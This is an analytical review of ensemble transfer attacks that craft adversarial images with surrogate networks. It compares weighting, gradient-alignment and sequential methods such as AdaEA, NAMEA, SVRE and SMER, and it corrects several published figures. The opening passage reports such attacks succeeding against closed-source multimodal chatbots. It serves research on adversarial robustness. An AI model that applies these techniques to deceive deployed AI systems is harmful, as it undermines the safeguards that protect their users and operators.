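Recent attacks on commercial chatbots that accept pictures also adapt their weights. The surrogates there are image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers called features. The attacker has no labels to work with and instead tries to give the altered picture the same features as a chosen target picture. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used five encoders. For each one they computed a score $A_k$ for how closely the features match, both for the whole picture and for its parts. The weights depend on how much that score has changed since the previous evaluation:

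$$w_k \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{A_k^{\text{now}}}{A_k^{\text{previous}}}\right)$$

An encoder whose score rises from 0.50 to 0.55 gets a ratio of 1.1 and about 11% more weight than one whose score does not change (derived here). The weights therefore stay close to equal unless the scores change sharply. Successive evaluations use darker and brighter copies of the picture, so an encoder can also gain weight because the change in brightness raised its score, even if the attack has made little progress.

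This study has the best controls of any discussed here. The team compared four weightings on six commercial models from the Gemini, GPT and Claude families, keeping everything else the same. Average success was 80.0% with equal weights, 81.7% with random weights, 83.2% with weights proportional to the current scores and 85.5% with the ratio rule. Random weights contain no information about the encoders, so the ratio rule's 3.8-point gain over them measures its value better than its 5.5-point gain over equal weights.

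Even that gain is uncertain. Each model was tested on only 100 pairs of pictures, so a single success rate near 80% has a standard error of about 4 points. Averaging over six models reduces the error, but less than it would if each model had been tested on different pictures. The team also chose three other settings with the ratio rule switched on, apparently using the same pairs, which favours that rule in the comparison. The ratio rule's average similarity to the target was only 1.3 points higher than that of equal weighting.

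### Is normalising the gradients enough?

Before crediting an adaptive rule, one would want to compare it with an attack that divides each surrogate's gradient by its own L1 norm and adds the results with equal weights:

$$g=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\nabla_x J_k}{\lVert\nabla_x J_k\rVert_1}$$

This removes differences in loss scale, saturation and sensitivity to the pixels in one operation, without scores or tuning. It also makes loss fusion and probability fusion identical, because with equal weights the two differ only in how they scale the same gradients (derived here).

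None of the five studies appears to include this control. The random and score-proportional weights in Jia and colleagues' comparison change each encoder's share but not the size of its gradient. Cai and colleagues equalised the losses, which corrects for different units but does not guarantee gradients of equal size. Liu and colleagues came close in 2016 with the first ensemble attack, which computed a separate Adam update for each surrogate, but they did not compare this procedure with a plain sum of gradients.

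AdaEA's results give some reason to suspect that normalisation would recover part of its gain. On CIFAR-10, AdaEA raised the success rate of FGSM from 12.8% to 36.9%. FGSM takes a single step, so the gain cannot come from changing the weights during the attack. It must come from a better balance between the gradients at the original picture, from the filter, or from both. The improvement on transformers at higher values of $\beta$ is also consistent with the convolutional networks having larger gradients that dominate the others.

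The filter probably does something that normalisation cannot, which is to leave a pixel unchanged when the surrogates disagree about it. When two normalised gradients point one way and two the other, their sum is close to zero, but without the filter the sign step turns even a tiny remainder into a full-sized change to the pixel. Running the filter on normalised gradients, with and without Chen and colleagues' adaptive weights, would show how much of AdaEA's advantage depends on adapting the weights.

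## How far do surrogate gradients disagree, and does removing the conflict help?

Different surrogates' gradients for the same image are nearly perpendicular. Averaging works well on such gradients, but it works less well when they oppose each other and also differ in size. Projecting out the opposing part has raised transfer success by only one to two percentage points. NAMEA, an attack designed to preserve what is particular to each network, has raised it far more, though it also changes several other things.

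### What has been measured

The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity, which AdaEA's filter also uses:

$$s(g_a,g_b)=\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert_2\,\lVert g_b\rVert_2}$$

A similarity of 0 means that the gradients are perpendicular (orthogonal), and a negative similarity means that they oppose each other. The sizes of the gradients don't affect it. If every entry is first replaced by its sign, the similarity equals the share of colour values on which the signs agree minus the share on which they differ, so a similarity of 0.1 means that 55% of the signs agree (derived here).

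Xiong and colleagues compared sign-processed gradients in this way across several convolutional networks and called the similarity "extremely low". They used only one image, so the result shows that gradients can disagree this much but not how typical that is.

Attacks can transfer despite such low similarity. Suppose the signs of two networks' gradients have a similarity of 0.1, and they agree no more often at large entries than at small ones. To a first approximation, a sign step computed on the first network then raises the second's loss by a tenth as much as one computed on the second (derived here). Across 150,528 colour values, a small majority of helpful changes can be enough to produce a wrong label.

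*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of object detectors, both convolutional and transformer-based, as part of designing a painted texture that hides a vehicle from them. It averaged the gradient similarity of each pair of detectors over a sample of pictures. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which have similar designs, had very similar gradients. But Swin-T, a transformer, was closer to the other convolutional detectors than YOLOv3 was, although YOLOv3 is itself convolutional. The type of network therefore doesn't reliably predict which models' gradients will agree.

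For classifiers, the evidence on transformers is less direct. Zou and colleagues added noise to 1,000 ImageNet pictures, covering the areas that mattered most to ResNet-18. Accuracy fell by up to 30% on convolutional networks but by less than 10% on transformers. They concluded that the two kinds of network rely on different parts of a picture, but transformers may also cope better with noise wherever it falls. The test also does not measure the direction of any gradient. Zhang and colleagues mapped the areas that several networks relied on in one picture of a bird. Most relied on the head, while MobileNet also relied on the body and ViT relied more on the background.

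### Perpendicular and opposed gradients

A picture with only two colour values shows why perpendicular and opposed gradients behave differently. The table gives the gradients of surrogates A and B, their average, and the rate at which each surrogate's loss changes along that average (derived here). The attack is untargeted, so a positive rate helps the attacker.

| Case | A | B | Average | Rate for A | Rate for B |
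|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Opposed, same size | (1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.4) | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Opposed, B five times larger | (1, 0) | (−3, 4) | (−1, 2) | −1 | +11 |

When the gradients are perpendicular, the average helps the attack on both surrogates, whatever the gradients' sizes. In the other two rows the cosine is −0.6. With gradients of the same size, the average still helps against both, but less than half as much. The average hurts the attack on A only in the last row, where B's gradient is much larger. In general, averaging two gradients with a negative cosine $s$ hurts the attack on A when A's gradient is shorter than $|s|$ times B's (derived here).

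The sign step weakens these guarantees somewhat. For example, the gradients (2, 1) and (−5, 10) are perpendicular and add up to (−3, 11), so the sign step lowers the first input value and raises the second, which reduces the first surrogate's loss. Here too, this happens because one gradient is much larger than the other.

With more surrogates, averaging also brings out what they share. Suppose $K$ surrogates have gradients of equal length, every pair has similarity $s$, and each has similarity $v$ to the victim's gradient. The similarity between their average and the victim's gradient is then (derived here)

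$$\frac{v}{\sqrt{\big(1+(K-1)\,s\big)/K}}$$

If $s$ and $v$ are both 0.05, a single surrogate's gradient has a similarity of 0.05 to the victim's, the average of four has 0.09, and the average of 16 has 0.15. Averaging helps because the parts specific to each surrogate point in different directions and largely cancel, while the shared part remains. Near-perpendicular gradients are a reason to average over more surrogates, and they don't need to be corrected.

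### Projecting out the conflict

Gradient alignment, one of the techniques in *Bag of Tricks*, changes only gradients that conflict with the rest. At each step the attack compares every surrogate's gradient $g_k$ with the mean $h_k$ of the other surrogates' gradients. If the two oppose each other, it removes the part of $g_k$ that lies along $h_k$:

$$g_k \leftarrow g_k-\frac{g_k\cdot h_k}{\lVert h_k\rVert_2^2}\,h_k$$

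The result is perpendicular to $h_k$. The attack then sums all the gradients, changed or not, and steps along the sign of the total.

In the last row of the table, A is (1, 0) and B is (−3, 4). With two surrogates, the mean of the others is the other gradient. The dot product is −3 and B's squared length is 25, so A becomes (1, 0) + 0.12 × (−3, 4) = (0.64, 0.48). A's squared length is 1, so B becomes (−3, 4) + 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). The total is (0.64, 4.48), and the sign step raises both values, which helps against both surrogates. Without alignment, the total would be (−2, 4), and the step would lower the first value and work against A.

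Scaling both gradients to the same length would have produced the same step, since (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) add up to (0.4, 0.8). When two opposed gradients have equal length, alignment lengthens their sum without changing its direction, so the sign step stays the same. When their lengths differ, alignment gives more weight to the shorter one. With any number of surrogates, the aligned total is still a weighted sum of the original gradients, so alignment is a form of adaptive weighting (derived here).

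With more than two surrogates, that weighting can work against one that disagrees with the rest. Suppose three surrogates have the gradient (1, 0) and a fourth has (−0.6, 0.8). Only the fourth conflicts with the mean of the others, and projection turns it into (0, 0.8). The total changes from (2.4, 0.8) to (3, 0.8). Along the total, the fourth surrogate's loss fell at a rate of 0.8 before projection and falls at 1.16 after it, so projection makes the conflict worse for that surrogate (derived here). If the victim resembles the fourth surrogate, alignment could reduce transfer.

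*Bag of Tricks* is also not entirely clear about when the projection applies. The main text applies it when the cosine is below zero, the pseudocode applies it when the dot product between the signs of the two gradients is negative, and the list of settings gives a threshold of 0.1. The difference could matter because, with a threshold of 0.1, two gradients that agree slightly would count as conflicting, and the projection would remove the part they share.

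In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of fusion rules, alignment raised transfer success from 72.4% to 74.3% with loss fusion, from 82.3% to 83.6% with logit fusion and from 73.5% to 74.8% with probability fusion. Three gains in the same direction on 10,000 pictures are unlikely to be chance, but they are small. Without alignment, loss fusion trailed logit fusion by 9.9 points, and alignment recovered 1.9 of them, so the kind of conflict that projection removes probably explains little of loss fusion's disadvantage. Removing alignment from a larger combination of techniques lowered success against five defences by 0.2 to 1.4 points.

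Realigning the gradients more thoroughly seems to help more, at least against detectors. For each small patch of the vehicle's texture, Liu and colleagues compute a matrix of dot products between the surrogates' gradients. They use its eigenvectors and eigenvalues to construct new gradients that are mutually perpendicular and equally long. They then add these up, giving more weight to detectors that still resist the attack.

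They compared this with a plain equal-weight sum when attacking a detector and a segmentation network together. Realignment lowered average precision from 37.4 to 24.2 on one unseen detector and from 41.2 to 28.8 on another. Realigning the texture in 16 by 16 patches, rather than all at once, raised the success rate from 71.0% to 82.1% on convolutional detectors and from 73.7% to 80.0% on transformers. That would make sense if the detectors' gradients agree on some parts of the vehicle and conflict on others.

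The method also equalises the gradients' sizes and adapts the weights, so these gains may not come from removing conflict. Because a detector and a segmentation network have different loss functions, much of the improvement over a plain sum could come from putting their gradients on the same scale.

### NAMEA: using the areas a network ignores

Zou and colleagues published NAMEA (non-attention enhanced meta ensemble attack) in November 2025. If convolutional networks and transformers rely on different areas, they reasoned, then the areas one kind ignores may be where the other is vulnerable. The attack therefore computes a gradient for the ignored areas separately, so that the stronger signal from the attended ones does not drown it out. Each of its 10 outer steps works as follows:

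1. The attack makes two copies of the current picture and runs 16 inner steps on them. Each inner step uses one surrogate, in random order, and every surrogate gets a turn before any repeats.
2. On the first copy, it takes an ordinary sign step along that surrogate's gradient.
3. It maps the surrogate's attention with Grad-CAM, a method that marks the areas which support the correct label. It covers the areas with an attention value of at least 0.6 on the second copy with random noise, and takes a sign step along the gradient of the result.
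4. After the last inner step, it adds the latest gradient from the first copy to the latest one from the second, with the attended area of the second set to zero. The real picture then moves along the sign of this sum.

A further module rescales the second gradient inside the networks. It amplifies the middle layers of convolutional networks and shrinks weak channels in transformers.

The paper calls the first gradient an attention gradient, but its equations don't restrict it to the attended area, so it covers the whole picture. The final sum contains gradients from only one surrogate, the last one drawn. The others influence it through the earlier inner steps, which moved both copies. Because those are sign steps, a surrogate with large gradients moves the copies no further than one with small gradients (derived here). NAMEA therefore avoids the imbalance in gradient size that makes conflict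 harmful, independently of its use of ignored areas.

The surrogates were the same four as in AdaEA's main experiments, two convolutional networks and two small transformers. The perturbation limit was 8/255, and the test set had one picture for each ImageNet label. The table gives average success rates in per cent, first on nine transformer victims and then on eight convolutional ones. DI-MI-FGSM is MI-FGSM with random resizing of the picture, and SMER is an attack that uses the surrogates one after another and learns how much weight to give each.

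| Attack | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | DI-MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 20.3 / 27.6 | 39.3 / 46.3 | 50.0 / 63.5 |
| AdaEA | 30.8 / 41.6 | 44.3 / 50.9 | 54.8 / 63.9 |
| SMER | 32.6 / 38.7 | 48.4 / 54.3 | 72.1 / 78.5 |
| NAMEA | 46.7 / 51.0 | 58.7 / 63.2 | 77.5 / 83.7 |

(The paper prints 47.6 as AdaEA's convolutional average with MI-FGSM, but its figures for the eight victims average 50.9.)

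Zou and colleagues report that NAMEA beats AdaEA by an average of 15.0 points and SMER by 9.6. The lead over SMER shrinks as the base attack improves, from about 13 points with I-FGSM to 5 with DI-MI-FGSM. NAMEA is slower, taking 0.91 seconds per image, compared with 0.70 for SMER, 0.10 for AdaEA and 0.03 for the plain ensemble.

The ablations suggest that both gradients matter. Average success dropped by 9.2 points without the gradient from the ignored areas, by 7.4 without the ordinary gradient and by 2 without the rescaling module. How they were merged mattered less, since NAMEA's masked sum beat a simple average by about 2.7 points. The second copy also doubles the number of gradients, which might have explained the improvement, but NAMEA still did better than a version that used random transformations instead of masking and the same number of copies.

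The experiments that varied the surrogates best support the team's explanation. With I-FGSM and three surrogates, NAMEA beat AdaEA on transformer victims by 7.7 and 10.4 points when the surrogates included both convolutional networks and transformers. The lead was 2.1 points with three convolutional surrogates and 4.2 with three transformers. NAMEA's lead was therefore largest where the networks should differ most, but the paper does not report how similar the surrogates' gradients were in these sets, so the link to gradient disagreement is an inference.

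### Noise to remove or information to keep?

Xiong and colleagues treat the variation between surrogates' gradients as noise that leads the attack to poor solutions, and they designed their attack, SVRE, to reduce it. AdaEA uses a filter for a similar reason, leaving a pixel unchanged when the surrogates disagree about it. Zou and colleagues object that this filter stabilizes the direction but reduces diversity. They also criticize SMER for using each surrogate fully without stabilizing the direction. Liu and colleagues also oppose discarding conflicting parts, because they may contain what is distinctive about a network.

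Both sides can be right, because the result depends on how similar the surrogates are to the victim and to one another. The surrogates' similarity to the victim, $v$, matters most in the formula for the average of $K$ gradients. If four surrogates each have a similarity of 0.05 to the victim, their average has a similarity to it of 0.06 when their similarity to one another is 0.5, and 0.09 when it is 0.05 (derived here). Disagreement among the surrogates then helps, because each contributes something the others lack. It hurts if the surrogates differ from one another because some are also less like the victim.

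Results from the vehicle experiments with different sets of surrogates fit this account. Attacks on Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, whose gradients are similar, transferred far worse than attacks on pairs that included YOLOv3, Swin-T or ViTDet. Adding dissimilar surrogates improved transfer at each step from two to four, but a fifth, RTMDet, added little because the others' gradients already covered most of its own. Liu and colleagues also warn that gradients can be too different to combine, but their evidence for this is weaker. An existing ensemble attack on very dissimilar surrogates transferred worse than an attack on one detector, but the two attacks differed in other ways too.

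The random transformations in *Bag of Tricks* should make the surrogates' gradients less alike, yet they raised attack success under all three fusion rules. For logit fusion, the gain was about three times as large as the gain from removing gradient conflict.

Results for variance reduction are mixed, so steadier gradients evidently do not guarantee better transfer. Xiong and colleagues found large gains for SVRE on convolutional victims. In Zou and colleagues' tests with mixed surrogates and MI-FGSM, SVRE raised average success on convolutional victims from 46.3% to 51.5% but lowered it on transformers from 39.3% to 37.1%. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, SVRE averaged 66.2%, against 66.8% for the plain ensemble, when the four surrogates were included, and 51.4% against 52.2% when they were not.

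In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023; not the AdaEA team) explicitly argue that reducing gradient variance need not improve transfer, although their own attack looks for pictures on which the surrogates' gradients agree. They support this claim by citing Yang et al. (2021), apparently *TRS*, a paper on training ensembles whose members are hard to fool with the same picture.

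What *TRS* proves concerns two networks, one under attack and one to which the attack may transfer. For targeted attacks, its lower bound has the form

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\;\ge\;C-k\sqrt{1-\underline{S}}$$

Here $\underline{S}$ is the lowest cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients over all pictures and labels. $C$ and $k$ depend on the attack's success on the first network, both networks' error rates and their smoothness (how slowly their gradients change from one picture to the next). Lower similarity reduces the guaranteed amount of transfer, but the actual amount can still be higher. If the attack nearly always succeeds on the first network and the other quantities are as small as the paper assumes, $k$ is about 1.4. The bound is then below zero for perpendicular gradients, so it guarantees nothing in the range where real surrogates seem to lie (derived here).

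The paper also explains why perpendicular gradients alone do not prevent transfer. If two networks are not smooth, their decision boundaries can be arbitrarily close together even when their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. Transfer is reliably low only when the gradients are perpendicular and the networks are smooth.

This only partly supports Chen and colleagues' claim. It shows that gradient similarity alone does not determine transfer between two networks, although its bounds for smooth networks do link similarity to transfer. It does not test whether reducing the variance among several surrogates' gradients helps against a third network.

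## Is it better to attack the surrogates together or one at a time?

Attacks that use the surrogates one at a time usually transfer better than attacks that fuse them at every step. In one comparison where both needed about the same amount of computing, they beat logit fusion by 3 to 6 percentage points. SVRE and SMER, which try out steps on single surrogates before changing the actual image, often gain more but run many times slower. An attacker with many surrogates can get a large gain with almost no extra computing by attacking a different small subset at each step.

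### The parallel with training

If crafting a picture is like training a network, with the surrogates as the training examples, then loss fusion corresponds to full-batch gradient descent, which averages over all the examples before every step:

$$\bar g(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x J_k(x)$$

Stochastic gradient descent picks one example at random and follows its gradient. An attacker can likewise pick a random surrogate $k$ and follow $\nabla_x J_k(x)$. The average of this gradient over all $k$ is $\bar g(x)$, so it is an unbiased estimate of the full gradient. A single draw can still be far from $\bar g(x)$, and the variance is larger the more the surrogates' gradients differ. Variance-reduced methods also use one random surrogate's gradient at each step, but correct it using a full average computed from time to time.

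Networks train on small random batches because a pass over millions of examples is slow. An attacker with four surrogates can easily use all four at every step, so attacking them one at a time is worthwhile only if the resulting adversarial images transfer better.

The sign step makes the parallel inexact. Suppose three surrogates' gradients at a pixel are +1, +1 and −5. Their mean is −1, so loss fusion lowers the pixel value. Three separate sign steps raise it twice and lower it once, for a net rise of one step. If the gradients hardly change along the way and there is no momentum, one pass through the surrogates moves each value by

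$$\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{sign}(g_k)$$

Every surrogate then counts equally, whatever the size of its gradient (derived here).

### Taking the surrogates in turn

Zhang and colleagues tested the simplest sequential attack, which takes an ordinary step on each surrogate in turn. On the same networks and pictures as their comparison of fusion rules, it had a transfer success rate of 85.2%, against 82.3% for logit fusion, the best of the simultaneous attacks. Shuffling the order of the surrogates during the attack, a technique they call model shuffle, raised the rate to 87.8%. (Their text gives the gain from shuffling as 1.6 points, but the two figures differ by 2.6.)

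The attack uses all four surrogates in each of its ten iterations, so it needs about 40 gradients, as many as a simultaneous attack. But it changes the picture 40 times instead of ten. If each change is still 1.6/255, a pixel can reach the limit of 16/255 within three passes. Part of the advantage may therefore come from moving further and updating more often.

Zhang and colleagues instead explain the result by describing attacking one model at a time as a greedy strategy, which is more efficient than pursuing several goals in parallel when the number of iterations is limited. They also present the sequential attack's first place as a consequence of their gradient analysis, but that analysis implies the opposite. They attribute logit fusion's success to the information about other surrogates that each surrogate's gradient contains. In the sequential attack, the gradient at surrogate $k$'s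 logits is $p_k-e_y$, which is the same as under loss fusion, apart from the weight, and contains no such information. By that argument, the sequential attack should do about as badly as loss fusion, which scored 72.4%.

A more likely explanation is that separate steps let saturated surrogates keep their influence. Under loss fusion, a confident surrogate has almost no influence on pixels where it disagrees with an unsure one. With separate sign steps, both move the pixel by the same amount, so the two steps cancel (derived here).

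This explanation depends on how the attack handles momentum. Standard MI-FGSM uses L1 normalisation, which gives the surrogates roughly equal influence, but Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode omits it. Without it, a saturated surrogate's tiny gradient would barely affect the accumulated momentum, and the sequential attack would resemble loss fusion with four times as many updates. Running loss fusion for 40 steps would show how much the extra updates matter.

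The team also offers as evidence a map of the regions that matter to the classification of one bird photograph. The important area was larger for the sequential attack than for logit fusion, but one photograph cannot establish that the larger area is the cause.

Shuffling probably helps because a fixed order makes the same surrogate the last to change the picture in every pass. It helped less as part of a larger combination of techniques, where removing it lowered success against five defences by 0.1 to 1.3 points. The Torchattacks library's version of LGV, an attack that trains one network further to produce many variants, uses one variant at a time in shuffled order by default. It can also draw variants with replacement, go through them in a fixed order or fuse the logits of several at each step.

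### How SVRE works

Xiong and colleagues based SVRE (stochastic variance reduced ensemble attack) on SVRG, a variance-reduced method for training. Each outer step computes the full ensemble's gradient once, then explores with single surrogates on a copy of the picture. With MI-FGSM as the base, the steps are:

1. Compute the gradient $g^{\text{ens}}$ of the fused loss at the current picture $x_t$.
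2. Make a copy $\tilde x_0=x_t$ and set an inner running total $\tilde G_0$ to zero.
3. Repeat $M$ times: draw a random surrogate $k$, correct its gradient, add it to the inner total and move the copy.

$$\tilde g_m=\nabla_x J_k(\tilde x_m)-\big(\nabla_x J_k(x_t)-g^{\text{ens}}\big)$$

$$\tilde G_{m+1}=\mu_2\tilde G_m+\tilde g_m,\qquad \tilde x_{m+1}=\mathrm{Clip}\big\{\tilde x_m+\beta\,\mathrm{sign}(\tilde G_{m+1})\big\}$$

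4. Discard the copy, add the inner total to the outer one and move the real picture.

$$G_{t+1}=\mu_1G_t+\tilde G_M,\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}\big\{x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(G_{t+1})\big\}$$

The bracket in the formula for $\tilde g_m$ measures how much surrogate $k$ differed from the ensemble at $x_t$. Subtracting it assumes that this difference is the same at the copy's new position. The inner momentum accumulates gradients within one outer step, and the outer momentum carries them from one outer step to the next. Both momentum factors are 1 in the experiments, so $\tilde G_M$ is the sum of the $M$ corrected gradients. The attack takes four inner steps per surrogate, or 16 with four surrogates, and each inner step is as large as an outer step.

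The table shows the correction for one colour value and two surrogates under loss fusion. At $x_t$ the surrogates' gradients are +3 and −1, so $g^{\text{ens}}$ is +1 (derived here).

| Position of the copy | A's gradient | B's gradient | Mean | Corrected, if A is drawn | Corrected, if B is drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At $x_t$ | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nearby | 2.5 | −0.6 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
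| Far away | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | −1.5 | 4 |

The first inner step is the same whichever surrogate the attack draws. The copy's value rises by 1.6 because the total is +1. If the copy is now at the "nearby" position and the attack draws B, B's own gradient is −0.6, but the correction changes it to −0.6 − (−1 − 1) = 1.4. The inner total becomes 2.4 and the value rises again. The correction brings the two possible gradients at this position much closer together, from 2.5 and −0.6 to 0.5 and 1.4.

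### Is the estimate unbiased?

Xiong and colleagues call $\tilde g_m$ an unbiased estimate of the ensemble's gradient at the copy. This is true in the table because the two corrected values always average to the mean. But it requires loss fusion and a $g^{\text{ens}}$ equal to the average of the surrogates' gradients, and the published attack meets neither condition.

The printed algorithm multiplies the gradient of the fused loss by $1/K$, although all three of the paper's fused losses already contain weights of $1/K$. With loss fusion, the average over the draws is then

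$$\bar g(\tilde x_m)-\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)\,\bar g(x_t)$$

With four surrogates, this removes three quarters of the ensemble's original gradient. In the "nearby" row, the average would fall from 0.95 to 0.45. A gradient component that all four surrogates share, and that stays the same as the copy moves, shrinks to a quarter of its size, while the differences between surrogates keep their full size (derived here). The factor may be only an error in the printed version. It would be correct if the fused loss were a sum.

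Xiong and colleagues fuse logits in the baseline, because earlier work found that this transferred best, and they describe SVRE without an inner loop as the same attack. If $g^{\text{ens}}$ comes from logit fusion while each inner gradient comes from one surrogate's own loss, the two do not match. Using the earlier identity $J_{\text{logit}}=J_{\text{loss}}+\log Z$, and leaving out the extra $1/K$, the average over the draws is

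$$\nabla J_{\text{loss}}(\tilde x_m)+\nabla\log Z(x_t)$$

An unbiased estimate would have $\nabla\log Z(\tilde x_m)$ as its second term. Instead, the disagreement term stays fixed at its value for $x_t$, so the bias can grow as the copy moves away from $x_t$ (derived here). The attack becomes a mixture of logit and loss fusion. It still beat pure logit fusion in the team's tests, so its success does not seem to depend on the estimate being unbiased.

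### Does the correction reduce the variance?

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. Far from $x_t$, the surrogates' own gradients are 0.5 and 2, which both point upward. The correction turns them into −1.5 and 4, so drawing A pushes the copy the wrong way.

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the surrogates' gradients around their mean, and assume it is the same at both positions. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a surrogate's deviation from the mean at $x_t$ and its deviation at the copy. After the correction the variance is

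$$2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2$$

The correction therefore reduces variance only if $\rho$ is above one half, and it doubles the variance if $\rho$ is zero (derived here). Training methods such as SVRG keep $\rho$ high by taking small steps. But SVRE takes 16 inner steps of 1.6/255 each, a total of 25.6/255, so the copy can move from the original picture to the 16/255 limit in a single inner loop.

A measurement in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* suggests that $\rho$ is low. When the same three surrogates were used at consecutive steps, the cosine similarity between the ensemble's gradients was only 0.0023, which is even lower than the similarity between different surrogates at the same step (0.0062). If each surrogate's gradients are as dissimilar between steps of SVRE's inner loop, the correction nearly doubles the variance after the first few steps. This is an inference, because the measurement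 was for an ordinary ensemble attack.

*Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (Tang, Wang et al., CVPR 2024) measured how far SVRE's gradient differed from the ensemble's average gradient. The difference kept growing over the ten outer steps, although SVRE should limit it.

### What SVRE gains and what it costs

Xiong and colleagues compared SVRE with logit fusion, combining each with five base attacks. TIM smooths the gradient, TI-DIM also resizes the picture at random, and SI-TI-DIM adds several copies of the picture at different brightness scales. In the held-out test, each of four ordinary convolutional networks served once as the victim. For the defended victims, all four served as surrogates. The table gives average transfer success rates in per cent, first for logit fusion and then for SVRE.

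| Base attack | Held-out network | Three adversarially trained models | Nine other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 62.8 / 79.0 | 22.4 / 34.0 | 29.4 / 40.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 84.1 / 93.6 | 44.0 / 54.2 | 48.8 / 56.0 |
| TIM | 86.0 / 91.3 | 67.1 / 84.4 | 64.2 / 77.4 |
| TI-DIM | 93.3 / 96.1 | 83.1 / 93.0 | 77.0 / 86.1 |
| SI-TI-DIM | 97.1 / 98.4 | 94.4 / 97.4 | 89.8 / 93.6 |

On held-out networks, SVRE's gain shrinks from 9.5 points with MI-FGSM to 1.3 with SI-TI-DIM, the strongest base attack, mostly because SI-TI-DIM already fails so rarely. SVRE eliminated 60% of the failures with MI-FGSM and 43% with SI-TI-DIM (derived here). Its results against the three adversarially trained models may be slightly inflated, because the team tested its settings on those same models. Success peaked at about 16 inner steps, while the best inner step size varied with the base attack.

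With four surrogates, SVRE computes nine times as many gradients per step as a simultaneous attack. The simultaneous attack computes four, while SVRE computes those four plus two in each of its 16 inner steps, for a total of 36. Storing the gradients $\nabla_x J_k(x_t)$, which do not change during the inner loop, would reduce the total to 20 under loss fusion and 24 under logit fusion, as long as the base attack does not transform the picture at random (derived here).

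To check whether extra computing alone explains the gain, Xiong and colleagues ran logit fusion with MI-FGSM for more iterations. Its success fell as the number of gradients rose, and it was still far behind SVRE at 360 gradients, the number SVRE uses in ten steps. This rules out longer runs as an explanation, but extra iterations are a poor use of extra gradients. The attacker could instead average gradients over nearby images, or run SVRE's inner loop without the correction. The paper does not include the second alternative, which would test variance reduction directly.

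Using a better base attack often takes less computation than other ways to improve transfer. In the table, logit fusion with TI-DIM does about as well as SVRE with MI-FGSM on held-out networks (93.3% and 93.6%) and beats it by 29 points on adversarially trained models. TI-DIM needs no more gradients than MI-FGSM. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, four fixed surrogates with random resizing succeeded 64.8% of the time and took 5.5 minutes for 1,000 images. SVRE with MI-FGSM reached 56.4% on the same surrogates and took 46.4 minutes.

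### SMER: single surrogates without the correction

Tang and colleagues argue that SVRE loses useful variety by pulling the surrogates' gradients towards their average. Their attack, SMER, keeps the inner loop but drops the correction. With four surrogates, it takes 16 inner steps. Each step attacks one surrogate, in a random order that covers all four before repeating any. SMER divides each gradient by its L1 norm before adding it to the inner total, so the surrogates contribute about equally.

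SMER also gives each surrogate a learned weight $\omega_k$, which multiplies that surrogate's logits. After each gradient it computes a reward, the fused loss

$$R=J\Big(\sum_i\omega_i z_i(\tilde x),\,y\Big)$$

and adjusts the weights to lower $-\ln R$. Tang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning. In practice it is an ordinary gradient step, since the attacker can compute how $R$ depends on each weight.

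The weights do less than their name suggests. The gradient of surrogate $k$'s own loss is

$$\omega_k\sum_c\big(p_c-e_{y,c}\big)\nabla_x z_{k,c},\qquad p=\mathrm{softmax}(\omega_k z_k)$$

and dividing by the L1 norm cancels the factor $\omega_k$ in front. A smaller positive weight then acts only like a higher temperature, spreading the upward push over more wrong labels. With two labels it has no effect at all on the picture (derived here). The weights therefore do not control how much each surrogate contributes to the step.

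The reward also shifts weight towards surrogates that the attack has already fooled. Suppose the correct label leads by 6 on surrogate A and trails by 1 on surrogate B, and both weights start at 0.5. With the paper's learning rate of 0.02, one update lowers A's weight to 0.38 and raises B's to 0.52 (derived here), which increases the fused loss without changing the picture.

In Tang and colleagues' ablation, success rose when they added learned weights to ordinary logit fusion, and rose again when they switched to attacking one surrogate at a time. In the first step the attack still fuses logits, so the weights change how much each surrogate contributes. The team did not test single surrogates without the learned weights, so the ablation does not show whether the weights help the final attack. Visiting the surrogates in random rather than fixed order added about 5 points, roughly twice the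 gain from shuffling in *Bag of Tricks*.

The main test of mixed surrogates used the same four networks as AdaEA's main experiments, with the usual perturbation limit of 16/255. The table gives average transfer success rates in per cent, first on five convolutional victims, then on six transformers.

| Base attack | Logit fusion | SVRE | AdaEA | SMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 61.7 / 55.8 | 67.1 / 49.3 | 75.3 / 75.4 | 79.0 / 75.6 |
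| MI-FGSM | 81.8 / 78.5 | 85.4 / 74.8 | 82.4 / 82.4 | 90.8 / 88.4 |
| TIM | 65.9 / 46.1 | 73.9 / 49.9 | 73.1 / 59.8 | 85.3 / 73.6 |
| TI-DIM | 73.0 / 45.7 | 82.0 / 55.7 | 75.4 / 55.6 | 95.3 / 84.6 |

SMER has the highest rate everywhere, although its lead over AdaEA on transformers is only 0.2 points with I-FGSM. SVRE does worse than logit fusion on transformers with I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. Zou and colleagues found the same weakness with MI-FGSM. This may be because SVRE adds up gradients at their original sizes, which lets one kind of network dominate.

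With TI-DIM, SMER also raised targeted success on three adversarially trained models to 27.3%, compared with 5.1% for SVRE and 2.3% for logit fusion. All three attacks ran for only ten outer steps, and targeted attacks often keep improving for much longer, so logit fusion might have partly caught up in a longer run. That would not explain SMER's lead over SVRE, which takes as many inner steps as SMER.

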